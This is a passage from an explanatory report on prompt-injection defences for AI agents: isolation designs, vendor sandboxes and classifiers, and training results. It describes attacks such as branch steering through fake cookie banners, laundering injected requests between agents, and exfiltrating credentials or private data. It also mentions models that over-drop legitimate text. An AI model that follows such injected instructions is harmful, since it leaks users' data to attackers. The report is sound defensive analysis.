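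The plans covered so many possibilities that they averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that never ran.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of an agent built on a leading commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On first attempts, it kept 28 per cent. An assistant that gets a task wrong four times before getting it right would be hard to use, and some wrong attempts can't be undone.

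The two versions differed most in token use. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, and the FIDES version 29.6 times. FIDES calls the planner at every step and sends it the full history each time, while CaMeL calls it once. Vendors pay for each token, so FIDES's overhead would be hard to justify in a mass-market product.

Isolation kept attackers from adding actions to the plan, but they could still influence which branch the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a second model couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones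 without also blocking harmless pages. Policies like CaMeL's offer little help because they can check the recipient of an email, but a click instruction gives only a point on the screen, which doesn't show what the click will do.

### Agents that call other agents

Products increasingly divide work among several agents, and isolating each one is not enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to two others, with all three protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker had planted a request to email the records to an outside address. The coordinator summarised the records without letting its planner read them, then put the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages.

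That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted request and added the extra email to its plan. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

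They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely by model, from 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1 to 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

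These runs used no data policies, so CaMeL provided only control-flow integrity. Without those policies, it would still send Bob's document to a substituted address. No attack succeeded under multi-CaMeL, which suggests that AgentDojo barely tests the attacks that CaMeL's policies are meant to stop.

These designs seem to reduce task completion less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models are better at writing a program that handles data they have not yet seen.

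### INFUSE and the coding agent

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, produced a less encouraging result. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks hidden in places such as project files and program output. The agent can run any shell command inside a sealed container. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs on average across 19 models.

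The researchers tested two defences that restrict an agent from outside the model, using five models and a smaller set of attacks. The first, a check in the style of CaMeL, derived rules from the user's request, fixed them before the agent read anything else, and compared each command with them. The second was Progent, another research group's system, which limits an agent to the permissions its task needs.

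The CaMeL-style check barely changed attack success, with differences ranging from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.2, all within the margin of error. Progent did no better, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attack success rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models where this was measured. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from completing 54 per cent of tasks to 17 per cent.

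Nguyen and colleagues limit these findings to their own "shell-level adaptations", with good reason. CaMeL protects an agent mainly by keeping untrusted text away from the planner and tracking data through a program. Rebuilding the coding agent that way was beyond the study's scope, so the researchers kept an ordinary agent that read everything, and they checked only the commands it produced. Progent expects structured tool requests with named arguments, so they had to break free-form shell commands into parts before applying its rules. The command filters in Adversa AI's survey did something similar, and did it unreliably.

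Two features of the test also made it hard for such a check to do well. The smaller set of attacks included no data theft, the attack that a data-flow check is best at stopping. An AI judge scored the runs and was told to count a run as compromised if the agent followed the planted instruction even partially. An attack could therefore have counted as successful even if the agent tried a forbidden command and the command was blocked.

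INFUSE is weak evidence against CaMeL itself, but better evidence about a shortcut that may tempt vendors, which is adding a final policy check to an otherwise unchanged coding agent.

### What stays outside the guarantee

Even a perfect implementation would let an attacker supply false content. The notes could name the wrong document, and the agent would break no rule by sending it if Bob is allowed to read it. An attacker can also send an email instructing the quarantined model to return an empty summary, so that the user never learns what the other messages said. Costa and colleagues did not count some attacks of this sort because the attacks altered text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything.

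False content can do serious harm when it reaches someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model drafting a reply can hide private data in invisible characters, or write instructions for the user's colleagues and their assistants. Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word spread similarly, through the text of documents the user had asked for. Isolating the planner would not have stopped it. Labeling the new document as untrusted might have, but only if the label stayed with the file and the next person's software enforced it.

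Policies are another weak point because users must write them and keep them up to date, which is partly why the CaMeL researchers say prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds such rules hard to think through and doubts that ordinary users should have to. Loose policies let attacks through, while strict ones send users more approval requests, which brings back the habit of approving everything.

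A policy also covers only what its author recognized as an action. The basic version of FIDES treats showing an answer to the user as harmless, so it checks only tool calls. A vendor could adopt that version and still have the Markdown image leak, unless it also restricted images or, as FIDES allows, applied the rules to the answer. Willison's 2023 proposal warned about images.

These designs are most limited on tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill as the bill directs, the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions, and a label can't separate the genuine ones from any that an attacker has added. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the right steps depend on the data in 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks, but in 44 per cent of its banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks.

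Hiding the text can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders can write them. The model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without looking at the description. The benchmark counted this as a success, even though the payment could just as easily have been legitimate, such as rent.

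Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant would lose little from isolation, because incoming mail should rarely determine what the assistant does next. Isolation is much harder to apply to a coding agent, which runs a test and reads the error to decide what to try next, because both the error message and the code may contain untrusted text.

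## How far have products adopted isolation?

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes recent research as converging on fixed rules that operate outside the model. Vendors have only partly adopted this approach. Most of the controls they have shipped limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but the model that plans the agent's actions still reads untrusted text.

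### Chrome's checking model

In December 2025 Google published the security design for a Chrome agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. The agent's planner, a Gemini model, reads web pages to choose its next step, so hidden instructions on a page can hijack it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares each action the planner proposes with the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's raw content. If it rejects an action, the planner has to try again, and after repeated failures can hand the task back to the user.

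Parker credits the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for Chrome's design. Their main protection is to keep untrusted text away from the planner, but Chrome isolates only the critic that checks the planner's actions. Parker says web content cannot poison the critic "directly", but it might do so indirectly, because a hijacked planner writes the action that the critic evaluates. An attack that fits the user's goal could also pass. If the user wants a cheap T-shirt, a hostile page might steer the agent to a dishonest seller, and buying a T-shirt there would appear to match the task.

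Letting the planner see the page avoids the large performance loss that Foerster and colleagues measured when they hid the screen from it.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can access during a task. A model that has not read the pages chooses the relevant sites, and the browser's code enforces the choice. An agent shopping for clothes should therefore be unable to open the user's webmail, even if a shop's page has hijacked the agent. The full design has separate lists for sites the agent may read and sites where it may also act, so that the model never receives an advertisement embedded from an unrelated site. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could do both. Parker says this was because Google could not find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected real tasks.

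Chrome also uses ordinary code to restrict web addresses written by the model to known public ones. Claude's page-fetching tool had a similar rule, but Ayush Paul still extracted data through the model's choice of links. The same method could in principle work on Chrome, but only if Chrome counted the attacker's pages as known and its site limits let the agent visit them.

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens anything on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". By August 2026, Berschadski was telling business customers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action (*Future Mode Part 2*, 2026). Parker's wording is probably more accurate, because Parker treats this check as a classifier that Google is still improving.

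### FIDES in Microsoft's developer tools

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. The model may follow them and read the file. But the file's contents are labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public information, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

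Ordinary code makes that decision. Developers have to switch FIDES on, and Microsoft calls the feature experimental. Once it is on, by default it hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined model that has no tools, much as Willison proposed in 2023. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public without any warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default for unlabeled tools.

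A later post, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, describes a prototype in GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot. The prototype keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after every tool result. Users must enable it with a feature flag, and it applies rules only to selected tools from GitHub's own connector.

Those rules address the leak that researchers demonstrated through the same connector in May 2025. The connector labels text from public projects as untrusted and text from private projects as private, so an agent that has read both cannot post in public. An agent that has worked on only one kind of project can continue without interruption. The labels have a weak point because the connector treats everything in a private project as trusted. If an employee copied a customer's bug report into a private project, the connector would treat the customer's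 text as trusted.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's business plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode turns off agent mode, automated research and file downloads, among other features. It also restricts images in replies, which blocks the Markdown image leak. ChatGPT can still browse, but only copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored. Since browsing sends no live request to the attacker's server, the attacker can't tell which page the model opens, and Paul's trick would fail.

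Ordinary code enforces these limits, so an injected instruction cannot override them. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, however, hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Lockdown Mode is off by default, a personal user can switch it off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex. In company workspaces it leaves some connected apps running, and administrators have to judge which ones could send data out. OpenAI advises them to let an app write anything, even a trusted app, only if they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result.

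Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged that the mode "has some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" but said that for people at elevated risk "the tradeoff is worthwhile". Willison (2026), who reproduced the statement, liked the design but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against data theft by determined attackers.

OpenAI says most users do not need the mode. That is reasonable for attacks aimed at a particular executive, but less so for a poisoned web page, which is not aimed at anyone specific.

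### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is a guideline for designers, so how it is enforced depends on the product. It applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

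An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the lethal trifecta, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete files.

The designer chooses which property to give up. An email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment without real mail. Or it could read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft.

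Less than six months later, attackers hijacked Instagram accounts using Meta's own support assistant, which had all three properties. Its design may still have satisfied the rule, because the rule allows all three if there is a reliable check, and Meta says separate code should have provided one.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents more often come with an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to any program the agent starts. This avoids the weakness that Adversa AI found in command filters, because the operating system blocks the connection itself, however an attacker words the command.

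Isolation defaults differ between products. As of June 2026, Codex ran commands without network access and let them write only in the project folder and temporary directories, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its web search used stored pages by default. The cloud version also removed secret keys before the agent started work. OpenAI's own staff use Codex with a list of expected network destinations, and unfamiliar ones require approval. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and page-fetching tools by default.

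Claude Code users had to turn on the sandbox themselves, according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, *Sandboxing*. The sandbox covered shell commands but not the agent's built-in file-editing tools. By default, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it.

Cursor asks users to approve commands by default and describes its more automatic modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It also offers a sandbox without network access. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users' allow-lists had often given the agent more permission than the users wanted.

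Sandboxes also make agents more convenient. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Adding the sandbox cut requests by 84 per cent. This convenience probably helps explain why sandboxes have spread further than CaMeL, which protects users but completes fewer tasks. According to Willison, most Claude Code plans have defaulted since August 2026 to auto mode, in which another model approves actions. Rehberger, who bypassed auto mode that month, still recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

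An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the network restriction matters. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee entered the prompt (a direct injection), defences that rely on the user's intent had nothing abnormal to detect. Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's commands could read most of the computer by default, so probably only the network block would have stopped the credentials from being sent out.

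The table shows which leg of the lethal trifecta each control removes.

| Control | Enforced by | On by default | Leg removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | A model | Built in | None, but it can veto an action | Parker |
| Chrome's site limits | Browser code, using a model's choice of sites | Built in | Private data on unrelated sites, and part of the way out | Parker |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Code | No | No fixed leg; it blocks dangerous combinations | Microsoft |
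| Copilot CLI prototype | Code | No | No fixed leg; it blocks dangerous combinations | Microsoft |
| Lockdown Mode | Code | No | The way out, except through permitted apps | OpenAI |
| Rule of Two | The designer's choice | Not a product feature | Any one, or none if a person approves | Meta |
| Codex sandbox | Operating system | Yes | The way out, for commands | OpenAI |
| Claude Code sandbox | Operating system | No, as of May 2026 | The way out, for commands to unapproved sites | Anthropic |
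| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Virtual machine | Yes | Files outside the chosen folder, and part of the way out | Anthropic |
| Zed's sandbox | Operating system | Yes | The way out, for terminal and fetch tools | Zed |

### How far Sophos's statement still holds

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar stated that no mainstream agent tool had adopted the dual-LLM or CaMeL designs, citing Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as examples.

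FIDES is the main qualification, because it includes a quarantined model and Microsoft released it that same month. But it is part of a kit for building agents, so it protects users only if a developer builds a product with the kit and turns FIDES on. The Copilot CLI prototype is closer to the tools on McKerchar's list. It tracks where data came from, as CaMeL does, but Microsoft does not describe it as hiding untrusted text from the main model. None of these releases makes either design the default in a tool that McKerchar named.

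Microsoft's FIDES announcement similarly describes most agents in production as relying on either a warning in the prompt or a hand-made allow-list. Microsoft was promoting an alternative, but the description fits many of the products that researchers have broken.

### Why the full designs have not spread

Isolation removes functions that people want. McKerchar has seen companies' trial projects fail because they restricted the agent too heavily for it to be useful, and Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's agent. Vendors also loosen isolation to make products more reliable. Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork inside its virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. It then moved the software that controls the agent outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts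 that code.

Developers also have to write the rules. To add a connector to Microsoft's experimental system, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. A company with ten connectors of 20 tools each would have to do this for 200 tools. Some policies also need current information. For example, before an agent posts in a Teams channel, the policy looks up the channel's members to check that all of them may read the message.

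Microsoft suggests a shortcut that uses hints many connectors already publish, such as whether a tool can destroy data. This saves work, but the resulting rules are cruder, and users may get more approval requests.

Older assistants are hard to convert because they put everything into one shared conversation, which FIDES would soon mark as untrusted. An assistant that read a web page in the morning might then need approval to edit a file in the afternoon. To avoid this, a vendor would have to divide the conversation or track its parts separately, and get connectors to supply labels. Microsoft makes the change easier to introduce by sending its labels in optional fields that existing products can ignore, but a product that ignores them gains no protection.

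Many tasks besides coding are hard to plan in advance. A research assistant, for example, cannot determine beforehand which sites it will need. McKerchar recommends giving agents fixed tools for the most sensitive systems, but concedes that an agent limited to such tools cannot improvise. A sandbox does not require a plan, so it suits this kind of work better. Meta admits that some popular uses fit its rule poorly, such as a background process that would have to keep stopping for a person's approval.

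### Have repeats become rarer?

The newest controls are too recent to judge. Developers have had FIDES since May 2026, and personal ChatGPT users have had Lockdown Mode since June. Google published Chrome's design only a year ago. Parker writes that Google's engineers check the success rate of automated attacks after each change, but gives no figures. OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for a small group of users, so even if it worked perfectly, most ChatGPT users would be as exposed as before.

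Products have used sandboxes for longer, with mixed results. Researchers got data out of Claude Cowork, Codex and Copilot Cowork even though all three restricted the network access of the agent's code. In each case the data left through a part of the product that the sandbox did not control. Anthropic reports the same pattern across its own products, where standard components such as the virtual machine held up and the network proxy it had built itself failed. Sandboxes are still an improvement, because an attacker now needs to find such a gap as well as fool the model. A count of disclosures would not show this improvement, because each successful attack still appears as one more leak.

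Comparing products would not settle the question either. Codex and Claude Code had different sandbox defaults in mid-2026, but they also differed in models, users and features, and researchers may have tested one more heavily than the other. The Copilot CLI prototype allows a cleaner comparison because a tester could run the same attacks with the feature flag off and then on.

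## Has training models to resist injected instructions made repeats rarer?

Sandboxes and labels limit what a hijacked agent can do. Model makers have also trained their models to resist hijacking, and by 2026 the best models resisted the great majority of attacks in published tests. But nobody has shown that this training has made repeats rarer. It doesn't close an outlet, and it helps only products that run on a model trained this way.

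### How the training works

This training aims to teach a model to put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and to give no authority to text from a web page, an email or a tool. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with turning this "instruction hierarchy" into a training method in 2024.

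*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. Developers first collect injections that work, often by training a second model to write them, and plant each one in material that the agent must read to do a task. In supervised training, they record what the model did when the material was clean and train it to do the same when the material is poisoned. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task with the poisoned material and earns one point if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and nothing otherwise.

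Resistance to injection has to be judged partly by whether the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent that stopped at anything suspicious would be safe but useless. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, but an email containing injected instructions usually also contains something the user needs.

Many products add classifiers, separate models that scan incoming text for injected instructions or check each action the agent proposes. A classifier has to interpret the text or the command, so an attacker can try to fool it too, whereas FIDES enforces its rules by comparing labels.

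### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that such papers tend to use fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, in which software or a person studies the defence, tries an attack and adjusts it based on the result. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

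Training did no better than the other approaches. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares the tool requests from the two runs. It failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent against one who did.

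These conditions favored the attacker. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and their software had access to each classifier's confidence scores. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets much less feedback. The study is therefore better evidence that the original tests were inadequate than that training doesn't work. Nasr and colleagues note that training did make image-recognition models more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout the process, rather than collecting them once at the start.

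Weak testing of defences has persisted. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still described many defences as initially reported effective but later found to have limited robustness.

### Gains in the newest models

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

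General ability did not explain the differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more, which suggests that vendors can't rely on greater capability alone to make models resistant. The most successful tactic was to plant fake reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely more on the style of a text than on its tag.

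When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may arise because some of the attacks were chosen for having already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, also show improvement. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

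OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In its August update on GPT-5.6, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks worked on the Sol version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October figures for GPT-6 Sol that work out at 0.01 per cent for direct attacks and 2.87 per cent for indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which were behind most of the serious cases since 2023, have therefore proved much harder to prevent through training.

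ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a higher indirect rate for another GPT-6 model, Astra, at 8.5 per cent, and 4.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Rates like these depend heavily on the attacks in the test, so the order of the models could change with a different set. A fair comparison would adapt the attacks to each model and change one thing at a time, the approach that Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents from a study of 14 models.

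Automated attackers have improved as well. In the 2025 study, people working together broke every scenario in a selected group, while the search software broke 69 per cent. OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections. On a copy of the Gray Swan competition, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. A laboratory with such a tool can produce new attacks for each round of training, which is closer to the method that worked for image recognition.

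### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has trusted these methods more than most vendors have, making auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. A second check scans web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions and warns the model if it finds any. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

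Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, failed 5.83 per cent of the time, though OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

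The result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. That rate would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks tuned on them.

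A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, or 0.4 per cent for 720 attempts. But ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, and if each of the 72 scenarios counts once, the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

In a more demanding test of the classifier, the safety firm Apollo Research worked with Anthropic and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of these attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

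Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

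The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Still, the gap is very large, and people added almost nothing to the classifier, catching only six commands that it let through. This is good evidence against relying on a tired user's approval. The test measured whether the reviewer recognised a dangerous command, regardless of why the agent proposed it, so it isn't evidence about injection.

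In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped injections. Later in August 2026, an outside researcher reported a working attack on auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

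### A low rate and a guarantee

The best-known success for a trained model came from a public challenge in June 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract a secret by email from an assistant built on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training was working, but warned that it didn't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. Irarrázaval had also told the model never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, a rule too simple for an assistant whose job is to act on its user's mail.

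The same model did far worse when it operated a computer by looking at the screen. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February system card, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

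A simple formula shows why repetition matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in the Gray Swan competition. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 500.

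Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong. For the screen-operating agent, it predicts 86 per cent after only ten attempts and almost 100 per cent after 200, where Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent. In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 each. The formula predicts that attackers would have broken about 80 per cent of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35 per cent.

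The main reason is probably that success rates differ between scenarios, which an average doesn't show. Suppose attacks work 36 per cent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 18 per cent, but repeated attacks will never succeed in more than half the scenarios. Competitors also spread their attempts unevenly, and a slightly reworded attack tends to fail for the same reason as the original.

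The formula can also make a system look too safe, because attackers learn. Deep and colleagues used software to send ten attacks a round to a chatbot whose instructions contained secrets. In one version, the prompt included a rule ranking those instructions above anything the user typed. The chatbot leaked little or nothing for 246 rounds, then leaked its secrets in round 247. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have estimated a very low p and missed the later leak. The experiment is weak evidence about models trained to resist injected instructions, because it tested direct injection against a ranking written into the prompt, with the model's safety filters off. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

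Their one complete success was a filter in ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions. It had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring also looked for exact text, so if the model disguised a secret, for example by spelling it backwards, the secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

For an attacker who sends the same email to many people, the expected number of victims matters more than the chance of one success. That number is the number of emails multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. A million emails at a success rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 1,000 victims on average. Since many recipients would be using the same model, the actual number could be close to zero or far more than 1,000.

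### More attacks, weaker agents

In November 2026, He and colleagues found that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a less resistant model. They ran two published attack tools on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, over 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33 per cent and collected 4,282. They then trained the model on each collection separately, using reinforcement learning. The strongest of three new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 47.5 per cent of test tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the model trained on the smaller one.

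The researchers think many of the injections were essentially duplicates. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, it gets more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so new phrasing or irrelevant text can count as variety. When He and colleagues sorted the injections by technique, they found that new techniques soon became rare in both collections.

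The effect is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test had only 40 tasks, so the gap was 19 hijacks against 11, and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups, but in the other two the difference was only one or two tasks. The training method also mattered. With supervised training, the same PISmith collection produced a Qwen model that failed in 12.5 per cent of tasks, the best result of all. Duplicates can't be the whole explanation, and He and colleagues offer them only as a likely part of it.

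Supervised training cut the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen completed from 62 per cent to about 50, and the share that a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed from 40 per cent to about 16. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attack tool a larger reward for techniques it hasn't used before and gives the agent more detailed feedback. Its agents failed in at most 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks against persistent attackers, with little loss of usefulness.

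A model can also resist injections by ignoring text that it should have used. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting questions in documents. A model asked to translate a document should translate the planted question, without answering it or leaving it out. None of 48 combinations of model, defence and settings did well at avoiding both errors. Versions of Llama trained with SecAlign almost never answered the question, but they left it out in more than a quarter of cases. Larger Claude models were more secure than smaller ones but also dropped more text.

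The planted questions were harmless, so answering one is much less harmful than sending out the contents of a mailbox. But a low attack success rate could partly reflect a model that skips anything phrased as an instruction. Such a model could drop a clause from a contract, and the user may never notice.

### Who learns from the training

Some of this knowledge is public. Staff from rival laboratories co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, and academics have published several training methods. The attacks are shared less widely. After the Gray Swan competition, each laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set.

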